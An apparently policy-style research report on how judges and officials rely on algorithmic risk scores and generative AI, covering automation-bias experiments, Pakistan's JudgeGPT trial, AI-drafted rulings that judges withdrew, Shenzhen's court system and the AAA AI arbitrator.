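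A judge who worries about her reputation will detain too many people, because the public hears about released defendants who commit violent crimes but never about detained defendants who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release can correct this bias by protecting her from blame. But it protects her equally when it is wrong, so it may persuade her to release someone about whom she has well-founded doubts.

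Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. The Virginia studies found much the same pattern at sentencing.

### What the reviews found

Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies in 2019 and found somewhat better results than the randomized trial in Dane County. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the use of a risk tool was associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. With reductions of that size, an incarceration rate of 50 percent would fall to about 39 percent, and a reoffending rate of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent.

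Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dane County shows how such bias can arise. In July 2016, less than a year before it introduced the Public Safety Assessment, the county changed its rules so that people waited about 48 hours for a first hearing, down from more than 65. During the trial, it also began sending text-message reminders to everyone under pretrial supervision and stopped requiring drug tests for all defendants. A comparison of the county before and after it introduced the score would have shown less time in jail and perhaps fewer missed hearings, and researchers might have credited the score with both. The randomized trial avoided this bias because the other reforms affected both groups.

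In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles to see whether risk tools widen racial and ethnic gaps. They found little evidence that the tools do, but also few good studies. The findings from Virginia and Kentucky suggest that a tool can make decisions more even where judges follow it, while judges' overrides make them less even. A study that looks only at the total will miss both effects.

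### Systems that officials rarely overrule

In Spain, officials who use two risk assessment systems almost always accept the score. Police use VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of questions, the software assigns a level of risk, and that level determines how much protection the police provide. A 2022 audit by the Eticas foundation reported that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95 percent of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending and informs decisions on leave and parole. According to press reports, staff change about 3 percent of its ratings.

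Accepting a rating saves time, but workload can't be the whole explanation for the contrast with American judges. Hanson and his colleagues dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, and he still departed from about a quarter of the recommendations he saw. The Utah judges, who could decide faster because they held no hearing, departed from half.

Fear of blame may matter more. A police officer who accepts a low rating can point to the system if the woman is later attacked. VioGén's rules also limited disagreement, because officers could raise the automatic rating but not lower it. American bail judges face a different pressure, since their safe course is often to demand cash whatever the score. That fits the Utah results but not those from Dane County, where the commissioner was more lenient than the recommendations. Local custom probably explains that leniency better, since nearly three-quarters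 of people arrested in the county had received only a signature bond in the years before the trial.

Kentucky's judges had to give reasons for overriding the risk score, but they still went back to deciding bail as they had before. Requiring reasons may discourage overrides only if a superior reads the reasons and can object. Police and prison officers have such superiors. Judges have appeal courts, but they are independent in their daily work and had settled ways of deciding bail long before they were given scores.

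The Spanish figures may also overstate how far officials defer. Officers answer VioGén's questions themselves, and some answers, such as how severe the violence was, require judgment. An officer who thinks a woman is in great danger can give answers that produce a high rating, and then has no need to override it. The Public Safety Assessment leaves less room for this, because separate staff calculate it from official records. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one condition at a time. The settings differ in country, profession and type of decision, so the gap between 3 or 5 percent and 52 percent can't be attributed to any single cause.

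### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance or show judges using scores as a mental shortcut. They cite the tool's declining influence in Virginia, which they think should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. Their conclusion fairly summarizes the research so far on American judges, in which judges use scores selectively and often hardly at all.

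However, frequent overrides are weak evidence against automation bias. To identify commission errors, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided alone, what the tool recommended, and which was right, and the override rate doesn't measure any of these. The judge in the earlier example who overrode 30 of a tool's 100 recommendations still followed 12 of its 20 wrong ones. She could have rejected good advice in easy cases and followed bad advice in difficult ones.

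A randomized trial comes closer, because it shows what judges do without the score. But an unchanged error rate can hide commission errors. Suppose a printout changes 56 decisions in 1,000, correcting 28 errors and causing 28 new ones. Researchers will find no change in the error rate, although 28 people received the wrong decision because of the score. In Dane County, among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, the printout moved about 13 in 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. Since the recommendations were harsher than they needed to be, some of those people probably did not need cash bail, but researchers can't tell from the trial which ones.

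Omission errors are even harder to find in court data, because they involve something the score didn't flag and the judge didn't mention. OxRec's swapped formulas went uncorrected for years even though Dutch probation officers used the score constantly. That doesn't prove the officers were complacent, since each saw one plausible result at a time. A falling rate of compliance, like Virginia's, doesn't prove that people are checking carefully either, because a judge who has stopped looking at a score will miss its errors as well as the cases where it is right and she is wrong.

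The high rates of agreement in Spain are just as ambiguous, because officers should accept 95 percent of the ratings if 95 percent are sound. The direct test would be to give officials some false scores and see whether they notice, which a court can't do with real defendants.

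## Laboratory evidence on over-reliance and loss of skill

No real defendant suffers from a false score in a laboratory, so researchers can plant wrong advice and see who follows it. One group gets the advice, and another decides the same cases alone. People also make mistakes without help, so only the extra errors count as over-reliance:

over-reliance = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

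Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to check 60 pictures of tissue for an invented disease, simply by judging whether most cells were dark or light. Half of the students also saw a label from a fictitious AI, which was right about 50 pictures and wrong about the other ten. The wrong labels raised the average number of errors on those ten pictures from 0.69 among students who worked alone (about 7 percent) to 2.21 (about 22 percent), even though the pictures clearly showed the correct answer. Results varied so much among students who saw the labels that a minority probably followed them most of the time while many ignored them.

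People can over-rely on advice and still decide better with it. Let a be the share of advice that is right, B the fall in the error rate when people get right advice, and H the rise when they get wrong advice. Then

net fall in errors = aB − (1 − a)H

Suppose court clerks err in 20 percent of cases on their own, in 8 percent after right advice and in 50 percent after wrong advice. Right advice then lowers their error rate by 12 points (B), and wrong advice raises it by 30 (H). If the machine's advice is right 90 percent of the time, it lowers the clerks' overall error rate by 7.8 points. If it is right only 70 percent of the time, it raises their error rate by 0.6 points.

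A court therefore needs to know how often its staff accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined New York's rules and guidance on AI in the courts, which demand careful human review. Williams found that research has hardly begun to measure how well reviewers catch legal tools' errors. Omissions are the hardest to catch. A lawyer can check a citation against a database, but nothing in a draft shows that a precedent is missing, so to find it she has to redo the research that the tool was meant to save her.

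### Why people stop checking

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch a set of gauges while doing other tasks. Some students also had an automated aid that announced problems and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

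Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed that workload and steady reliability contribute to over-reliance on automation. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. Participants whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

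When a system is very reliable, each check is also less likely to find an error. Suppose an arbitrator needs half an hour to check a draft award properly. If one draft in five contains a serious error, she finds one every two and a half hours on average. If only one in 100 does, finding one takes 50 hours on average, and with a full caseload she will be tempted to spend that time on other work.

Professionals make the same errors in their own field. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9 percent when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

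### Predicting reoffending with a machine's help

People have deferred less in experiments on criminal justice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then showed them a computer's prediction and let them revise their own. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

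That figure understates the advice's influence, because participants had no reason to change a prediction that the computer shared. If participants and the computer agreed in 65 percent of cases, for example, participants switched in 7 of every 35 disagreements, or one in five. Agudo and colleagues think the advice had less influence because participants knew that the computer was right only 68 percent of the time and had already committed to an answer.

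Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw an algorithm's risk estimate predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The participants, recruited online, were also poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The estimates reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. However, participants followed a high estimate more readily if the defendant was Black and a low one more readily if he was white. A score with no racial bias could therefore still widen a racial gap.

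Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern among officials. In three Dutch experiments, they gave participants advice about schoolteachers' contracts and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed no such tendency. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more cautious.

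These results don't give a single rate of over-reliance, partly because an experiment's design can affect how readily people follow advice, as Raji and Liu argue. Grgić-Hlača's participants answered before seeing the computer's advice and knew its record, whereas Vicente and Matute's saw the label together with the picture and had to discover its errors for themselves.

### Mock jurors

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 Japanese participants, in which a judge and an AI recommended different sentences. Participants read about a murder and chose between prison and a suspended sentence on an eight-point scale. For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were swapped. Some of the cases called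 for sympathy, such as that of a woman who had killed her violent husband. The researchers expected participants to side with the judge in those cases, but swapping the recommendations made no difference to their choices.

The researchers infer that jurors may take an AI's opinion as seriously as a judge's. But the result would have been the same if jurors had ignored both opinions, and the experiments had no group without recommendations to rule this out. The cases also had no correct sentence, so we can't tell from them whether anyone relied on the AI too much.

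A risk score may also influence a decision for which it is irrelevant. In Belgium and the Netherlands, courts can see a defendant's risk of reoffending before they decide whether he is guilty. *Justice at Risk* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this information on 368 Belgian students, 236 Dutch students and 75 Belgian adults eligible for jury service, using an assault case with inconclusive evidence. Describing the defendant as high risk did not produce more guilty verdicts. However, participants found his denial more credible when they read that he was low risk, and those who believed the denial convicted less often. De Beuf and colleagues want the experiment repeated with judges.

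### The few experiments with serving judges

Experiments with serving judges are rare. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a field trial of a chatbot, randomly varied AI access and training among 1,559 judges in Pakistan. Two laboratory-style experiments instead gave judges written cases with or without a risk assessment.

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a drug offender. He was either a casual labourer who had dropped out of school or a computer technician with a degree. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probability that he went to jail or prison:

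| | Poorer offender | Better-off offender | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | 52.8% |

The risk information was identical for both men, yet it made judges about 15 points harsher on one and 15 points more lenient towards the other. These effects cancel out in the average, which would have suggested that the information had no effect. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty makes a defendant seem less blameworthy to judges who are thinking about blame, but riskier to judges who are thinking about risk. They chose a borderline case, where such considerations can most influence the decision, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary cases.

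*What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) found a weaker influence. The study gave 139 judges a file on a teenager who had committed a theft, describing either many risk factors or few. Some files added that a well-supported tool had given him a matching risk rating. Among judges who read about the high-risk teenager, 56 percent recommended a restrictive placement if the file mentioned the tool and 49 percent if it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool had more influence on treatment, raising the share who recommended an intensive programme from 79 to 96 percent. The judges' recommendations also became more uniform. Fewer than one in ten of the judges invited took part.

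Neither experiment included a wrong score, so neither measured automation bias. Jonnson and Viljoen's rating always matched the description, so judges could have worked out the risk level for themselves. A better test would put a "low risk" label on a file that describes repeated violence and count how many judges noticed the mismatch.

Lawyers may trust language models too little rather than too much. Harasta, Novotna and Savelka (2024) showed legal documents to 75 lawyers and law students, who preferred those they believed a human had written. This bias might make them review AI drafts carefully, or lead them to reject good ones.

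### Blame for departing from advice

Someone can follow wrong advice without believing it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an official who is worse off after an error if she made it by going against a recommendation. A judge, for example, might fear an audit or a newspaper story, or might regret such an error more.

Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will offend or miss court if released, after she has taken into account whatever the recommendation tells her. Let w be the cost of detaining someone needlessly and r the cost of releasing someone who then misbehaves. Release has an expected cost of pr and detention one of (1 − p)w. The two are equal when

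p = w/(w + r)

She should release anyone below that level of risk. If the algorithm recommends detention, however, a bad release also brings her blame, b, and the threshold falls to

p = w/(w + r + b)

If w is 1 and r is 3, the judge should release people with a risk of up to 25 percent. If the recommendation is to detain and b is 2, she releases only those below about 17 percent, and detains people between 17 and 25 percent even though she thinks they should be released. A recommendation to release can raise the threshold. If she would then face blame of 1 for detaining someone needlessly, the threshold becomes (1 + 1)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 40 percent. Whether she releases a defendant whose risk she puts at 30 percent would therefore depend on the recommendation, even though her estimate already accounts for the information in it.

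The model is mathematical and does not itself test officials' behavior, but evidence from Kentucky supports it. Albright (2024) estimates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Such a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a release turns out badly, which lowers r in the formula and so raises the threshold.

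Volunteers in a laboratory have no career to protect, so most experiments on advice-taking may understate how often an official would follow advice she doubts. Teaching her about automation bias would not help much, because she already knows that the advice may be wrong.

### What remains when the machine is gone

Wrong advice can also affect decisions that people later make alone. In a second experiment, with 199 people, Vicente and Matute took the AI away after 60 pictures and had everyone classify another 25. People who had worked with the AI kept making its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a similar change in a group of clinicians, whose decisions shifted, apparently unintentionally, after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions.

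People may not influence one another in the same way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw how other people had classified 100 groups of faces as mostly happy or mostly sad. Seeing these classifications did not amplify participants' bias.

Learning something false by copying a machine's error is different from losing a skill. The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

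A drop of a fifth in a few months is alarming and unlikely to be due to chance. But the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres did many more examinations in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. A trial that randomly gave some doctors AI and later tested all of them without it would separate these explanations from a loss of skill.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Judging involves similar mental work, and judges have no equivalent of the simulators in which pilots practise emergencies.

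Nobody appears to have measured whether judges lose skill after relying on AI. Risk scores are less likely than language models to cause such a loss, because American judges often override the scores and still have to read the file and hear the lawyers. Losing the ability to predict reoffending also wouldn't matter much if most judges predict worse than the score, as they did in Angelova and colleagues' study. Losing the ability to find the decisive issue in a long file would be more serious, because judges need that ability to check a machine's draft.

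Courts could measure loss of skill without knowing the right outcome of every case. They could test judges on invented case files containing an expired deadline or a contradiction between witnesses, once before the judges start using an AI and again a year later. The results could then be compared with those of judges who never used it. New judges would need separate study, since they may never acquire the skills that experienced judges could lose.

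### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's assessment. Officials usually see the assessment first. In RisCanvi, the system used in Catalan prisons, they then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. Agudo and colleagues suspect that the assessment acts as an anchor, as the prosecutors' demands did in the German sentencing experiments.

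They tested this with 150 people in Spain, who each read witness statements in three criminal cases. All the statements in a case pointed towards the same verdict. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Some participants saw its assessment before giving their own verdict, and others gave their verdict first. In this experiment and a second one, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them first.

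Part of that result follows from the design, because people who gave their verdict first could not yet have been misled about that case. The result shows that a wrong assessment can distort how people read fairly clear evidence, but it gives weaker support for the claim that people will keep a verdict they reached alone after seeing that the machine's assessment differs. In another experiment by Green and Chen, which addresses that claim more directly, people who estimated a defendant's risk, saw the algorithm's estimate and then answered again were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all.

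Buçinca and colleagues found a similar benefit when people chose healthier ingredients for a meal. Those who answered before seeing an AI's wrong suggestion followed it less often, though they still sometimes did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A court that lets judges choose their own software may therefore end up with a version that protects less against over-reliance.

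Deciding first has another weakness if the judge can then ask the machine to support the decision. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites research in a Chinese court where judges reached a decision and then prompted a language model to justify it. The model neither influenced nor tested their decision, and the judges could easily overlook errors in reasons that supported what they already thought.

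### Reasons, warnings and better screens

Having to justify a decision can make people check more. In a later cockpit experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than others. Making students accountable for being fast or for handling several tasks well did not have the same benefit, so a court that mainly monitors how quickly judges clear cases should not expect more careful checking.

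Courts also have to decide which decisions need reasons. If a judge must explain only her overrides, as in Kentucky, she has to write an extra page when she disagrees with the recommendation but not when she agrees. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, that pushes her further towards the recommendation. Requiring reasons based on the file for every decision would remove this difference, but I know of no experiment on judges that compares the two rules.

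The evidence on warnings is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that instructions could prevent automation bias, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI. A warning may work in a short experiment but lose its effect after people have worked with reliable AI drafts for a year.

Designers can also change what the algorithm shows the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that it should sometimes withhold its recommendation or answer "don't know" when it is least certain. The judge would lose a little information, but she could use her own knowledge of the case without fear of contradicting the algorithm. For language models, Nielsen and colleagues recommend showing several answers side by side and highlighting where they differ, because an ordinary chat window shows only one. Both proposals are plausible, but neither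 group tested its proposal on judges.

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that helps reviewers check the AI's advice. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the claim. The researchers audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment. The court should have denied four outright, awarded less in four, and required corrections in 37 before granting judgment. The researchers' assistant, built on GPT-4.1, reports whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements and links each answer to quotations and tables in the file.

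Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without an AI assistant. Those who had it were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took 26 percent less time per requirement. Students alone were right 78 percent of the time about whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, compared with 86 percent for the assistant alone and 88 percent for students with the assistant. The assistant alone scored 93 percent on whether the creditor had asked for more than the original claim, but students scored 90 percent with or without it.

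The results show only faint signs of over-reliance. Students with the assistant caught 16 of 24 defects concerning the debtor's address, compared with 18 for students without it, and 13 of 17 concerning the balance of the debt, compared with 14. Differences this small could easily be chance. The gain in accuracy may also be partly due to speed, because the software marked as satisfied any requirement that a student had not reached within ten minutes.

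The experiment also doesn't show that the citations prevented over-reliance, since no group received the same advice without them. Earlier research gives some reason to favour citations over other explanations. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people what had influenced an AI's prediction made them more likely to accept its errors, and argue that an explanation helps only if the reader can use it to verify the answer. The students used the assistant for only one four-hour session, so the experiment couldn't test whether complacency builds up over weeks of mostly correct advice. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court of what happens when staff use the assistant every day.

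## Generative AI at work in courts and arbitration

Some courts have given language models to judges working on real cases. The largest experiment was in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood and colleagues built a chatbot called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts. About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559 from 118 courts, volunteered for a course, and the researchers randomly assigned both access to the chatbot and the type of training.

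JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, picks the ten passages that match best, and gives them to the model along with the question. The answer cites the passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented citations less likely but does not rule them out.

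One group received JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on using it for research, summaries and drafting, with practice in checking its answers. A second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took the general course and had no access to JudgeGPT.

| | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
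| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT and changed what they used it for. They more often asked it to improve or summarise a text, and less often asked it open legal questions, for which language models' answers are more likely to be fabricated and take longer to check.

In the follow-up survey, however, 55 percent of the control judges said they used generative AI frequently, and targeted training raised that share by about 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with other chatbots the judges found on their own, rather than with no AI.

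### How large the gain in speed was

Pakistan's court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had been assigned JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. In the median district, where that share was about 20 percent, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no such judges. This increase equals 6.3 percent of the average district's total.

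If the other judges in the district worked at their usual pace, the trained fifth must have resolved about 6.3/0.2, or 32 percent, more cases each. That is a large increase for a tool they opened about 60 times in 40 weeks. The trained judges may have shared what they learned with colleagues, or used other chatbots more. Some of the difference may also be unrelated to JudgeGPT, because keen judges volunteered and some districts may have had more of them.

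The researchers found no important differences between the districts beforehand, and the result held when they left out one region at a time. But they had only one year of records after the training, and they added this outcome after registering their plan for the trial. The evidence that JudgeGPT helped courts resolve more cases is fairly good, but the size of the gain is much less certain. The researchers' estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved $38.50 depends on the size of that gain, because they valued the extra cases at the salaries of the judges who would otherwise have been needed.

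### Why appeals and good writing are weak evidence

Faster decisions could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues checked whether appeals to other judges within the district courts rose. When the share of trained judges was 20 percentage points higher, there were about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a drop of less than 1 percent. The drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that appeals rose.

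The number of appeals depends on how many rulings are wrong and also on how often the losers decide to fight them. They may give up because they have no money, or because the reasons look convincing. Suppose a chatbot doubles the number of wrong rulings but makes them more persuasive:

| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against them | 10 (10%) | 8 (4%) |
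| Correct rulings | 900 | 800 |
| Appeals against them | 9 (1%) | 8 (1%) |
| Total appeals | 19 | 16 |

These figures are invented, and nothing suggests that JudgeGPT doubled errors. But a court that tracked only its appeal rate would count the result in this example as an improvement. Knowing how many appeals succeeded would help, but appeals in Pakistan often take years.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 rulings judges had submitted through the course. They used a GPT model to compare rulings by the same judge from before and after the training, without labels showing which came first. The model chose the later ruling in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample made the same choice as the model about 71 percent of the time, and as each other 73 percent of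 the time.

The model therefore seems to measure something that lawyers value, such as clear reasoning. But a clear, well-argued ruling can still rest on a misread contract, and someone who reads only the ruling can't tell. Independent lawyers could check for such errors by re-deciding a random sample of cases from the full files, without knowing which judges had used JudgeGPT.

In the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept, in nearly 60 percent of prompts. In about a fifth, they had already settled the legal conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked JudgeGPT to do more of the thinking, for example to assess the right decision or write an order with little guidance. Over-reliance is most likely in this last group, but it isn't possible to tell from the logs how often it happened.

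### How many judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 American federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 62 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. Thirty percent of the judges said they used AI for it themselves, and about 40 percent said others in their chambers, such as law clerks, did.

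Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. About 69 of the respondents had used AI. The share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the judges who didn't reply had used AI, to 91 percent, if all of them had. The true figure is probably not near either extreme, but the survey can't establish that most federal judges have used AI.

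The judges' answers about AI rules in their chambers are concerning. Only a fifth formally banned AI, while a third permitted or encouraged it, 18 percent discouraged it without banning it, and 24 percent had no official policy. Training made a large difference to how judges in Pakistan used the tool, but nearly half of the judges in this survey said their court administration had not offered them any.

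Judges used AI products made for lawyers more than general chatbots. These products search legal databases, but research cited in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), a feature for The Verge, found invented or incorrect answers in two leading ones, from LexisNexis and Westlaw. Both companies say they have greatly improved their products since the tests.

Judges may also use AI when they have little time to check its output. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead* (2026).

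*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen, describes focus groups with British judges. Trial judges would not let AI establish the facts, because that can depend on which witness is telling the truth. Judges saw more room for AI to help on appeal, where a lower court has already found the facts and setting them out again is tedious. One could imagine a cheap AI tool settling a £500 dispute over a used car, but not deciding whether to send someone to prison or take children from their parents.

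Several Supreme Court justices wanted to keep writing their own judgments. One explained that judges think the result through as they write, so a judge given a finished draft may lose a chance to notice that her first impression was wrong. However, 11 of the 12 participants sat on the High Court or above, and one sat in a county court. Judges with heavier caseloads might accept more help with drafting.

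### Two rulings that judges withdrew

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings containing false statements generated by AI. Both later wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, to explain what had happened.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order of 20 July named plaintiffs who were not part of the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements from people who did not appear in the court record. After the state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, Wingate replaced it and at first described the mistakes as clerical. In October he told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. His chambers normally reviewed drafts several times and checked their citations,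 but this draft went onto the public docket before that review.

Judge Julien Neals issued the New Jersey ruling on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. It misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. A defence lawyer pointed out the errors in a letter, and Neals withdrew the ruling in July. By then, lawyers in another investor lawsuit had cited it as authority.

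Neals blamed an intern, a law student who had used ChatGPT for research without permission. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), he told Grassley that the student's law school also prohibited this. Neals, too, said the draft had come out before his chambers finished reviewing it. His ban on AI had been only verbal, and he put it in writing afterwards.

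Both judges said that the normal review had not taken place, so neither case shows that a careful reviewer would have missed the errors. Lawyers who knew the case and had a reason to look for mistakes made the last check. A person without a lawyer might not have noticed a false quotation.

Wingate responded by having a second clerk review every draft and having printed copies of the cited cases attached. This should catch invented cases, but not omissions.

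A judge can also be criticized for using AI when no error has been proven. In a February 2026 decision in a Texas election case, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit commented on an interview in which the trial judge had discussed using AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reproduces the passage. The appeals court was unsure whether the judge had been discussing the same case, but it repeated Grassley's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not come to believe that judges outsource their judgment.

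The trial judge was Xavier Rodriguez, who also co-wrote the survey. Public rebukes like this may make judges more careful, but they also give judges a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Lawyers who don't know that a judge used it have less reason to check the ruling for the mistakes AI tends to make.

### AI-drafted reasons in Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, use AI in their ordinary work. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) describes the system in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), based largely on an interview with Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong. The city's intermediate court began the project with a technology company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to it full time. The system went live on 28 June 2024 and had been used in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026. China's highest court has included it in a national platform, which 23 courts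 are testing before a wider launch.

Before a hearing, the system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and lists the points in dispute. It then suggests questions for the judge to ask, a feature court officials consider most useful for inexperienced judges. After the hearing, the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the system drafts the reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. In 2026 the courts added an AI agent that can plan a task and answer questions using the case file. The system first handled civil and commercial cases and now covers criminal and administrative ones too.

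Liu stresses that the judge decides before the AI writes the reasons. This order protects the judge from copying a machine's verdict, but the AI can still influence the decision because it has already summarised the file and listed the disputed points. The judge may overlook anything it left out.

The order also leaves the risk that a judge will overlook errors in reasons that support what she already thought. Liu and his colleagues call this an "echo of bias" and suspect that it gets worse as models write better, but Liu says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it.

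The number of cases measures only how widely the courts use the system, since using it for a short summary and using it for a full set of reasons could each count as one case. The main outside evidence in Yicai's report comes from Liu, who interviewed about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them. Many judges had resisted the system at first but came to use it often because it saved time. Judges with small loan cases had little use for it because those cases need hardly any reasoning, and judges disagreed about whether it helped with very complex cases.

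Liu also considers the risk that the system will invent law very low. It retrieves legal texts from an official database, and Chinese judgments rely on statutes, so it doesn't have to search for precedents. The judges he spoke to agreed. But interviews can't reveal errors that the judges missed. To find those, researchers would have to compare judgments with case files, or at least read large numbers of judgments. Chinese courts published about 11 million judgments online in 2025, up from 5 million in 2023 but well below the 19 million published in 2020. Liu wants the courts to publish every judgment.

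### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The opt-in AI arbitrator for written construction disputes, mentioned at the start of this report, goes further than the Shenzhen system, because it proposes who should win. The association's description in American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* and Feiner's account of its screens give these steps:

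1. Both parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises the submissions, lists the claims and sets out a timeline and the main issues. The parties say whether it has left out or misunderstood anything.
3. A human arbitrator reads this material and confirms or edits each issue.
4. The system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis.
5. The system drafts an award with reasons and references to the evidence. The arbitrator edits it and signs the final version.

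The American Arbitration Association's AI system uses OpenAI's models. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, so it may have learned any errors that the arbitrators share.

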